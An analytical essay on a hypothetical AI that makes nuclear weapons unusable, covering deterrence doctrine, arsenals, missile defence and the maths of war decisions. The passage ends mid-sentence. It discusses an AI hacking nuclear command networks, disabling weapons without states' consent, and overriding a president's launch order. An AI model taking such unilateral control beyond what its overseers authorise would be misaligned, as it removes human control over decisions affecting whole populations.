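# If an AI made nuclear weapons unusable: what would happen to deterrence and great-power war

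## What nuclear deterrence does, and what a nuclear-blocking AI would take away

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and most of them use the threat to deter both nuclear attacks and invasions or other large attacks with conventional weapons. A nuclear-blocking AI ("the block" for short) is a hypothetical AI system whose only task is to stop anyone from using nuclear weapons. If one worked perfectly, no state would have to fear a nuclear attack, but no state could threaten one either. A country that relies on that threat to keep out a stronger neighbour's army would need another way to do so.

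### How the threat works

Pakistan, for example, has smaller conventional forces than India and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Suppose an Indian government considers sending armoured divisions across the border to capture and hold Lahore. It may be confident of winning the land battle, but it also has to consider what Pakistan would do with its roughly 170 nuclear warheads while losing. Pakistan might not use them, since India would retaliate with its own. But India can't be sure of that, and even a one-in-twenty chance of losing several cities would outweigh almost anything it could gain in Punjab.

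The nuclear threat doesn't stop all fighting. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought their most significant armed conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional, and India did not march on Lahore. It is hard to say whether nuclear weapons explain that restraint, because India may not have wanted Lahore anyway. Some scholars think that nuclear weapons make limited clashes like this one more likely, a claim known as the stability-instability paradox.

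A threat to retaliate also depends on having weapons that would survive an attack. If India could destroy every Pakistani warhead in one surprise attack, known as a disarming strike, Pakistan's threat would be empty. Worse, Pakistan would know this and have a reason to fire early in a crisis. The remedy is second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how the superpowers took some time to build nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis than later plans did. For a time, the United States kept bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened silos protected missiles, but enough silos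 to guarantee retaliation also meant enough missiles to threaten the other side's forces. Submarines were a better solution because an attacker could not find them all. Britain still relies on this and keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times.

When each side can retaliate after anything the other does, a nuclear attack amounts to suicide. Strategists call this mutually assured destruction. Its stability depends on how well each side can hide its weapons. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have escaped fairly unharmed, or at least might have believed so, and mutual fear could have been enough to start an all-out war. Technology may be moving some way in that direction. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with space sensors and other tools,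 now lets militaries track targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. Kristensen and Korda list several motives for the nuclear modernization under way in all nine nuclear-armed states, and judge that the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important.

### First use, and promises to allies

Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons against an invading army is a threat of first use, meaning use before the opponent has used them. It is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. A government whose cities have already been destroyed has little left to lose by striking back, but using nuclear weapons over a lost province invites the destruction of everything the government still holds. States make the threat anyway, and keep its conditions vague, because even a small chance of nuclear war may be enough to deter an attack.

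The United States is one of them. Its 2018 and 2022 policy reviews both left room for first use in extreme circumstances, in response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks" on itself or its allies, and officials have confirmed that the policy stands, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024, apparently widening the range of cases in which it might use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda add that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could make it rely more on nuclear ones.

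China and India have pledged no first use, though India makes an exception for retaliation against chemical or biological attack. China repeated its pledge in a white paper in November 2025. Outsiders disagree about how far to trust it, because China has been loading missiles into new silo fields and building an early-warning system that would let it launch before incoming warheads land. Launching on warning of a nuclear attack would still be retaliation if the warning were correct. Some arms-control advocates want every nuclear-armed state to adopt a similar policy. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, urges these states to agree that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

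In extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to retaliate for an attack on an ally. This promise is even harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on itself. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The United States has responded in part by keeping weapons close to the places they protect. SIPRI estimates that 100 to 120 American B61-12 bombs are at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain.

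Other countries have begun to offer guarantees alongside the American one. In July 2025 Britain and France signed the Northwood Declaration, which commits both to respond to any extreme threat to Europe and allows them to coordinate their nuclear forces. Two months later, Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that the pact made Pakistan's nuclear capabilities available to the Saudis, but he is also reported to have said that nuclear weapons were not under consideration, so nobody outside the two governments can be sure what the pact covers.

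### Who holds the weapons, and which limits remain

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use and the rest were retired. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and Russia and the United States held nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The table gives SIPRI's stockpile estimates, with the American figure from The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*.

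| State | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| France | about 290 |
| United Kingdom | about 225 |
| India | about 190 |
| Pakistan | about 170 |
| Israel | about 90 |
| North Korea | about 60 |

These estimates come from outsiders and are uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command, for instance, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

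No treaty now limits the size of any of these arsenals. The last one that did, New START between the United States and Russia, expired on February 5, 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not replied by the time the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The expiry also ended the two countries' publication of official data under the treaty.

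Among the older agreements still in force, the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons and the Outer Space Treaty bans placing them in orbit, but neither sets a numerical limit on any country's arsenal. The United States wants a new agreement that includes China. Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that, as of December 2026, there were no negotiations with either Russia or China.

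### Where the idea of a narrow protective AI comes from

The idea of a nuclear-blocking AI grew out of a much broader proposal, the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This system would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build something better, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel conceded that installing it would require either one party to seize power or governments to cooperate far more than they do.

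Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. Giving the AI only one prohibition to enforce would leave its designers fewer goals to get wrong. But a system able to stop nine countries from using their nuclear weapons would still be powerful, so much of the objection still applies.

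Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" starts from the threat. It holds that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it acquires extraordinary powers of preventive policing, global governance, or both. But Bostrom also allows that targeted measures can partly protect against particular dangers, and the main example is tighter control of certain biology laboratories. Bostrom does not propose a machine that blocks nuclear weapons. That idea comes from giving Goertzel's guardian a single target of the kind Bostrom had in mind.

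Nuclear use is an obvious thing for an AI to block. Only nine states have the weapons, and the fissile material in them is difficult to produce, so the AI would have few states to watch. The forbidden act is also easy to define. An AI policing dangerous biology would have to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, but a nuclear explosion over a city is unambiguous. Governments also already agree on the aim, at least in words. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

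Current uses of AI in nuclear forces are very different from a nuclear-blocking AI. Analysts assume that AI mostly does supporting work there, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring. The closest policy proposal is probably Kimball's suggestion of automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would disallow AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A nuclear-blocking AI would also stop a president's own order to launch, which a firebreak would not affect.

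### What a perfect block removes

Suppose, then, that the block works, that it covers all nine states at once, and that every government knows this. (The knowledge matters, because a threat that people still believe in still deters.)

Deterring nuclear attack becomes unnecessary. India no longer needs warheads at sea to discourage a Pakistani nuclear strike on Delhi, because no such strike can happen. Neither side in a crisis has to worry about losing its arsenal to a nuclear strike. Nuclear blackmail also ends, because nobody can carry out the threat.

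Countries still need to deter conventional attacks as much as before, but nuclear weapons can no longer do it. The Indian government that was weighing a march on Lahore no longer faces a one-in-twenty chance of losing cities, only a land battle that it expects to win. It may still decide against the war because of the cost, on moral grounds, or because it has no use for Lahore, but Pakistan's warheads are no longer a reason to hold back.

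Some states would therefore lose much more than others. China's declared aim is to deter others from using or threatening nuclear weapons against it, and a perfect block would achieve that with no loss to China. Pakistan would lose its main counterweight to India's larger army. The United States would no longer face the one danger that could destroy it within hours, but its allies in Europe and Asia would lose whatever protection they get from the chance that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

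Some states would lose more deterrence than their declared policies suggest. An invader could not be certain that China would keep its no-first-use pledge if Chinese armies were collapsing, so Chinese warheads probably discourage invasion whether or not China says that is their purpose. States that now keep open the option of nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would lose that deterrent too.

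Nuclear weapons can also protect an aggressor, because a state that has them can invade a neighbour and use the threat of its arsenal to warn others against coming to the neighbour's aid. Russia's nuclear weapons are one reason why NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not sent their own forces to fight there. A perfect block would remove that restraint on NATO as well as the one that protects Lahore.

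## How an AI could make nuclear weapons unusable

A nuclear weapon can destroy a city only if it survives until someone wants to use it, an order reaches its crew, a missile or aircraft carries it to the target, and the warhead goes off. An AI could block any of these steps. It could find and disable the weapons in advance, interrupt the orders, shoot down the missiles, or control a lock that the owners themselves had fitted to their warheads.

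Most of the published analysis is about a related problem, whether AI could help one state carry out a disarming strike on another. Blocking all nuclear weapons is harder in two ways. A disarming strike has to succeed once, against one rival, while a block has to hold against nine states for as long as any of them can build new weapons. The strike would also probably use nuclear weapons, which a nuclear-blocking AI can't do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that in most unclassified models, the attacker works out roughly where a mobile launcher is and then bombards the area with warheads. The AI would have to locate each launcher much more precisely.

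### Finding and disabling the weapons

Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, but they are hard to destroy. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon.

Road-mobile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find, because crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Machine learning looks well suited to finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can get through, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which supplies training pictures. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area to search by orders of magnitude. But a state can counter this cheaply by hanging nets over more roads, building dummy launchers or driving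 the real ones faster, and none of this requires an AI as good as the searcher's.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines make very little noise compared with the sea around them. They sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an AI that missed one could leave more warheads usable than Pakistan has.

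AI might help find submarines by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale imagines a dense constellation of radar satellites that detect the surface wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, to find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

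Specialists in submarine warfare doubt that AI will make missile submarines easy to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for "the next 20 years and beyond". One reason is that noise, jamming and decoys limit what any algorithm can extract from sensor data. Another is that the submarines operate in waters that are hard for an enemy to search. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Russian and Chinese ones stay in defended waters near home, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where their own navies can install and maintain sensors far more easily than a distant enemy can. Better sensors would therefore help Russia detect American forces hunting its submarines in the Barents Sea more than they would help those forces find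 the submarines.

A newer study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), reaches a similar view. It finds that, of the technologies in this debate, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. If that is right, Pimpale's satellites would not add much. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Bracken's claim that militaries can already track submarines with AI and space sensors.

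How reassuring the 20-year forecast is depends on which of Stefanick's reasons matters more. The limits on sensor data come largely from physics, and a more capable AI would face the same noisy ocean, though it might invent a new kind of sensor. The argument from geography depends on the United States, Russia and China improving their sensors at about the same pace, and a country with a very large lead in AI would improve its sensors faster than the others.

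AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that could expose submarines and mobile launchers might also offer new ways to deceive the searcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a suggestion by RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". A searcher that had found 50 launchers would then be unsure how many were real.

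An AI system used to find and disable nuclear weapons would disarm only the builder's rivals unless the builder chose to disarm itself too. The builder already knows where its own submarines are, and nothing forces it to disable them.

### Interrupting the orders

Warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links connect a head of state to missile crews. The American network has more than 150 such systems. An AI that broke into such a network might stop a launch order without tampering with any weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the hardest to assess.

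The AI would need lasting access to networks that are probably among the best protected in the world. States run several of these networks in parallel, on different frequencies and with different software, and some of the equipment may not be digital at all. Testing malicious code on the real network could look like the start of a disarming strike, so its developer would have to test it on a model, which would be only as accurate as the developer's intelligence about a very secret system. The attack would have to work separately against each of the nine nuclear-armed states.

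Even successfully cutting communications might not prevent a launch. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so British crews can evidently fire without a new order from London. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had wiped out the leadership. An AI would still have to deal with these arrangements, so cutting communications may mainly give it time to do something else.

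### Shooting down the missiles

Missile defence is the route on which the US government is already spending heavily. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against missile attack from any adversary, including Russia and China. Its most controversial part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would ram enemy missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are still burning. At that stage a missile is bright and easy to follow, and it hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys. Later, the defender has to tell real warheads from cheap decoys flying beside them at 20 times the speed of sound.

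At any given moment, nearly all orbital interceptors are too far away to stop a particular missile. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many a defender would need. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time available for the interception. That time is the missile's burn time minus the "release time", which is how long the defender takes to detect the launch, identify the threat and send an interceptor.

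Take an interceptor that flies at 6 kilometres per second and a release time of 45 seconds. A large Russian SS-18 missile burns for about 250 seconds, which leaves 205 seconds and a reach of 1,230 kilometres. A missile built to burn for only 100 seconds leaves 55 seconds and a reach of 330 kilometres. The area that each interceptor covers shrinks with the square of its reach, so the defender would need roughly 14 times as many of them. (This ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate and the size of the launch area.)

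AI could help by deciding faster. If it cut the release time to 15 seconds, the reach against the fast-burning missile would rise to 510 kilometres and the fleet could be less than half the size. But Lair and colleagues say that a 15-second release leaves practically no time for anyone to make a decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake. They also think Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

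The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defence matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars, with 60 percent going to the orbital layer. Its design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, each costing $22 million and lasting about five years, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. That fleet could engage ten missiles at once. Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

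The programme's plans are more modest than the order. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In September 2026 he said the priority was defence against rogue states and against surprise attacks on the national leadership (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A first stage, built mostly from existing equipment, is due by 2028, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035. Flight tests of the orbital interceptors should begin in 2027. Funding is uncertain. In November, Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

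Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles, and a state could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy's port. As a model for smuggling, Winter-Levy mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia.

Orbital interceptors suit a universal block because they circle the Earth. A fleet that covers Russian launch sites also passes over American ones, so an AI could treat every launch alike. Golden Dome will not do this because its purpose is to defend the United States, although Ronald Reagan offered to share an earlier version with Moscow.

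### A lock that the owners install

Nuclear-armed states could also agree to let an AI lock their weapons. American weapons already have coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep anyone without the right code from setting them off. Every warhead in the world could require an additional code that the AI holds and never releases. The AI would then not need to find submarines or intercept weapons in flight.

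To lock every warhead, an AI would need access to all of them and a way to be sure that there were no others. Kristensen and Korda's figures for most arsenals are outsiders' estimates, and a government that wanted to keep 20 warheads back could probably hide them. Inspectors would also have to see enough of each weapon to check the lock without learning how to build or disable the weapon.

The bigger weakness is that the owner keeps the warhead. The engineers who designed it can take it apart, remove the lock and put it back together, or build a new one from the same material. This might take days or months, and the AI might notice and warn others, but it couldn't physically stop them unless it also had some of the powers described above. A government would have the most reason to break the lock when it was losing a war, which is also when the lock matters most.

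Such a lock could bind all nine nuclear-armed states equally, including whichever one built the AI, but it would bind only the states that agreed to it. If one refused and the rest agreed, it would have the only usable nuclear weapons in the world, so the others would have little reason to go first.

### Whether an AI lead could make a block affordable

Pimpale argues that finding submarines and intercepting missiles on the scale needed for a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost.

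The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles, and runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents per dollar, and an attacker who keeps building missiles runs out of money first.

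Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by roughly a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. Much of the evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration. Nearly all of this is intellectual work that AI might do. Components are also expensive for reasons that have little to do with materials. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

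The example requires the interceptor to become a hundred times cheaper, but the forecast is for a factor of ten. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, which would help the defender a lot but not give it the cost advantage. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. If AI did all the research and administration at those two companies for free, production costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of today's spending, so production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Perhaps it could, if the suppliers of star trackers and other parts automate too.

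The example also understates the cost of interception. The Congressional Budget Office's design uses 7,800 interceptors at $22 million each to counter ten missiles, or about $17 billion per missile before replacements. Even a tenfold reduction would leave the cost at $1.7 billion per missile. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, but less than $1.7 billion. Pimpale's plan could use a smaller fleet than a block that relied on interception alone, because it needs interceptors only for the few missiles that survive a disarming strike. But a nuclear-blocking AI couldn't begin with a nuclear strike to reduce the number of missiles.

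Winter-Levy and Lalwani raise a different objection, which cheaper hardware would not remove. An attacker has to be nearly certain of disabling every silo, launcher and submarine at the same moment, without being able to test the plan, while the opponent adds nets and decoys. Cheap satellites produce more data, but they can't show whether the opponent has found a way to fool them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for an exception, a "fast takeoff" in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. If AI then produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, there could be a "window of vulnerability" in which the rivals' weapons are exposed. The rivals may not even know, because a sudden improvement in how one country analyses the intelligence it already collects would be almost invisible, whereas a fleet of interceptors takes years to build in full view.

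They expect political and institutional limits to last longer than technical ones. A president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have good reason to doubt it, and armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Those limits would do more to hold back a state considering a disarming strike than to prevent a block on the use of nuclear weapons. An AI already authorized to disable weapons on its own would not have to convince a president at the time, although someone would have had to trust it enough to give it that authority.

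On present evidence, ordinary progress in AI seems unlikely to let anyone block the nuclear weapons of Russia, China and the United States without their consent. A fast takeoff might, but nobody can tell how likely that is by studying today's sonar.

### How close to perfect it would have to be

Suppose a state launches 1,000 warheads and the block stops each one independently with probability *p*. On average, 1,000 × (1 − *p*) warheads arrive, and the chance that none arrives is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰.

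| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Against a large arsenal, a system that stopped 99 percent of warheads would almost certainly still let through enough to destroy several cities. Smaller arsenals are easier to block. If Pakistan launched all of its roughly 170 warheads, a system with a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one would still have about a 16 percent chance of letting at least one through. To bring that below 5 percent, the system would need about a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

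If an interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping a warhead, two independent shots raise the chance to 99 percent and four raise it to 99.99 percent. But the shots may not be independent. A decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the other three as well.

The same average can also hide a very different risk if failures happen together. Suppose a block normally stops every warhead but has a one in 1,000 chance of failing completely because of a single software fault. On average, one warhead in an attack of 1,000 still arrives, as in the table's second row. The chance that none arrives is 99.9 percent instead of 37 percent, but there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. A block that works by breaking into networks or controlling locks would probably be more like this, because one mistake or clever countermeasure could defeat it everywhere.

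Experts disagree about whether stopping some but not all nuclear weapons is worthwhile. Academics mostly hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would change little, since the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Both views can be right, because blocking 99 percent of the weapons would save an enormous number of lives in a nuclear war but still leave an invader with plenty to fear.

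### Who has to believe in it

India would stay as cautious as before if its government doubted that the AI could stop every Pakistani warhead, even if the AI could. If the AI had no such ability but a bluff convinced India that it did, Pakistan's threat would no longer deter India, although the warheads would still work. TWZ's report quotes the Congressional Budget Office making a similar point about missile defence, whose strategic effects depend on how capable an adversary thinks it is.

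The builder would find it hard to convince other states that the block works. It could invite them to fire unarmed missiles over an empty ocean and watch them fail, but that would show only that the block works against a few missiles on a day known in advance. It would be weak evidence that the block could stop a massed attack with new decoys. A demonstration can also reveal the method. Once an AI has proved that it can get into a command network, the network's owner will start looking for the way in. If the builder keeps the method secret, the block may last longer, but governments will continue to fear weapons that no longer work.

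Other governments would also need to know whose weapons the AI stops. A universal block disables the builder's weapons too, while a one-sided block leaves the builder with the only usable arsenal. Pimpale calls the second outcome nuclear primacy and thinks a state that had it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. China or Russia would struggle to tell an American system that had disabled everyone's missiles from one that had spared America's. Promises wouldn't settle the question, and neither would an inspection if the builder could change the software afterward.

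The most dangerous case may be one in which two governments disagree about whether the AI's block on nuclear weapons works. If India trusts the block and Pakistan does not, India may send its divisions towards Lahore and Pakistan may try to fire its nuclear weapons. The result would depend on whether the block worked, which neither government could have tested beforehand.

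## How the choice for war changes when it cannot turn nuclear

Suppose again that both governments know the block works. Whether India then marches on Lahore depends on how much the nuclear danger was holding it back.

### A calculation for an attacker

Let *p* be the attacker's chance of winning, *V* the value of what it would win, *c* the cost of the conventional fighting, *r* the escalation risk (the chance that the war turns nuclear) and *D* the damage a nuclear war would do to the attacker. A government that weighs only these things attacks if

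*pV* − *c* − *rD* > 0

Suppose India has a 60 percent chance of winning something worth 100, and would lose 30 from the fighting and another 1,000 from a nuclear war. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.) If the risk of escalation to nuclear war is 5 percent, attacking has an expected value of 60 − 30 − 50 = −20, so India doesn't attack. Removing that risk raises the expected value to +30, so India attacks. The break-even risk is 3 percent.

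If nuclear war would cost India 10,000 instead of 1,000, a risk of only 0.3 percent would be enough to stop it.

The block might change India's mind even if India wasn't sure it would work. If India gave the block an even chance of working, it would put the risk of escalation at 2.5 percent instead of 5, and the sum would come to +5. But if nuclear war counted as a loss of 10,000, India would have to be more than 94 percent sure of the block before it attacked.

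If Lahore were worth only 40 to India, the sum would be −6 even with no nuclear risk, so the block would not change India's choice.

Governments also choose how large an attack to make. The table compares three actions India might take. The numbers are again invented, and a nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000 for India.

| Action | Escalation risk | Result at twice this risk | Result at this risk | Result with no nuclear risk |
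|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 0.1% | +3 | +4 | +5 |
| Seizing a strip of border land | 1% | −2 | +8 | +18 |
| Marching on Lahore | 5% | −70 | −20 | +30 |

India's best option is air strikes if the nuclear risks are twice those listed, seizing the strip if they are as listed, and marching on Lahore if there is no nuclear risk.

### The stability-instability paradox

The table also illustrates the stability-instability paradox, the claim that the safer two states feel from nuclear war with each other, the freer they feel to fight below that level. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) credits the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart with stating the idea in 1956 and the American political scientist Glenn Snyder with working out its logic in 1965. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war. A threat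 to start one in response to a limited attack is therefore hard to believe, which makes limited attacks safer.

During the Cold War, American strategists worried that a very stable nuclear balance might encourage the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe. Some wanted to make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear, which they called "coupling". The strategist Colin Gray argued that the United States could not safely accept a nuclear balance so stable that it ruled out first use, as Jervis recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*.

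A simpler claim is that fear of nuclear war limits how large any war can grow. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis gives three reasons nuclear war is so frightening: the destruction would be far greater than in any earlier war, neither side would escape it, and it could happen within hours, which might leave no time to negotiate. A state losing a conventional war can usually ask for terms before the damage becomes unbearable.

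The two claims are compatible, since a secure nuclear balance may make small wars more likely while the remaining danger of escalation keeps them small. India and Pakistan's limited conflict in May 2025 fits both.

A perfect block is the most extreme case of the paradox, because no nuclear war can happen at all. It also removes the limit on how large a war can grow. That limit exists in an ordinary stable balance because a state facing conquest might use its nuclear weapons in desperation, so an invader has to stop short of that point.

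How much this adds depends on where the danger of escalation comes from. In Kroenig and Trager's formal model, it comes from the advantage of striking first. One state decides whether to start a conventional war, and then both decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. If either could destroy most of the other's arsenal by launching first, both launch, because the weaker side would rather use its weapons than lose them. Both foresee this, so neither starts the war.

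As nuclear weapons become harder to destroy, conventional war becomes possible. Beyond a certain point, making them still harder to destroy has no further effect, because any state willing to fight a conventional war already prefers it to launching a nuclear strike. If no other factor mattered, a block on nuclear use would change little between the United States and Russia, whose submarines already give them a secure second strike.

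A block would matter more to them if a losing state might launch in desperation, or if a war could turn nuclear without either government wanting it to. The model leaves out desperation, because both states make their nuclear decision before they know the outcome of the conventional war. It also leaves out accidents, though Kroenig and Trager mention them as another possible cause.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

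The economist Thomas Schelling thought many nuclear threats were believable because the side making them lacked complete control over the outcome. Around 1960 the hardest case for American strategists was West Berlin, which NATO could not defend with conventional forces. An American president was unlikely to choose national suicide to defend Berlin, but a war there might have turned nuclear anyway, through an accident, a third country's action or a breakdown in decision-making. Schelling described this as a threat in which "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling*, 2017).

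On this view, American nuclear weapons near the front in Europe were useful even if they wouldn't have helped NATO win a land war. They made it more likely that a Soviet invasion would lead to a nuclear exchange neither side had chosen.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet officer in Cuba had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue. Jervis uses this example of events escaping control to argue against a strict version of the paradox, in which a stable nuclear balance leaves allies exposed to limited attacks. That would be true only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other". In practice they are not, so a conventional attack is dangerous even when nobody would deliberately answer it with nuclear weapons.

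A perfect block would stop both the deliberate launch that a president probably wouldn't order over Berlin and the accidental or unauthorized launch whose risk Schelling was counting on for deterrence.

Standard accounts of nuclear brinkmanship had mostly ignored military strength and treated a crisis as a contest over who would run the greater risk. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) added military strength to the model. In Powell's model, a state that uses more conventional force also makes nuclear escalation more likely. It therefore holds some of its force back, and holds back more when the defender is likely to be the more determined side. When the nuclear balance is less stable, each increase in force raises the risk of escalation more, so large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely.

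States can try to work around this trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is more likely to work if the attacker has a military option that can succeed without the conflict escalating further than the attacker wants. India's air strikes in the table would be such an option if they achieved their purpose.

If the block were perfect, India would no longer have a nuclear reason to prefer the smaller operation. Using more force would improve its chance of winning and risk only conventional losses. There might then be fewer border clashes and more invasions, because a government that used to settle for a strip of land could try to capture the city.

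Nuclear risk can also encourage war. Kroenig and Trager point out that it can make a state with a stronger army hold back, which may encourage a weaker state to start a fight. They expect this to be the exception. In those cases, a perfect block would discourage the weaker state, because its opponent could respond with full conventional force.

### How large an army the defender would need

A defender could try to make up for the lost nuclear danger by building a larger army. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models this choice. The defender first decides how strong an army to build. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over the disputed territory, but if they fight, the conflict could turn nuclear by accident or through unintended escalation.

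The risk grows with the length of the war, and wars between evenly matched armies last longest. If *q* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

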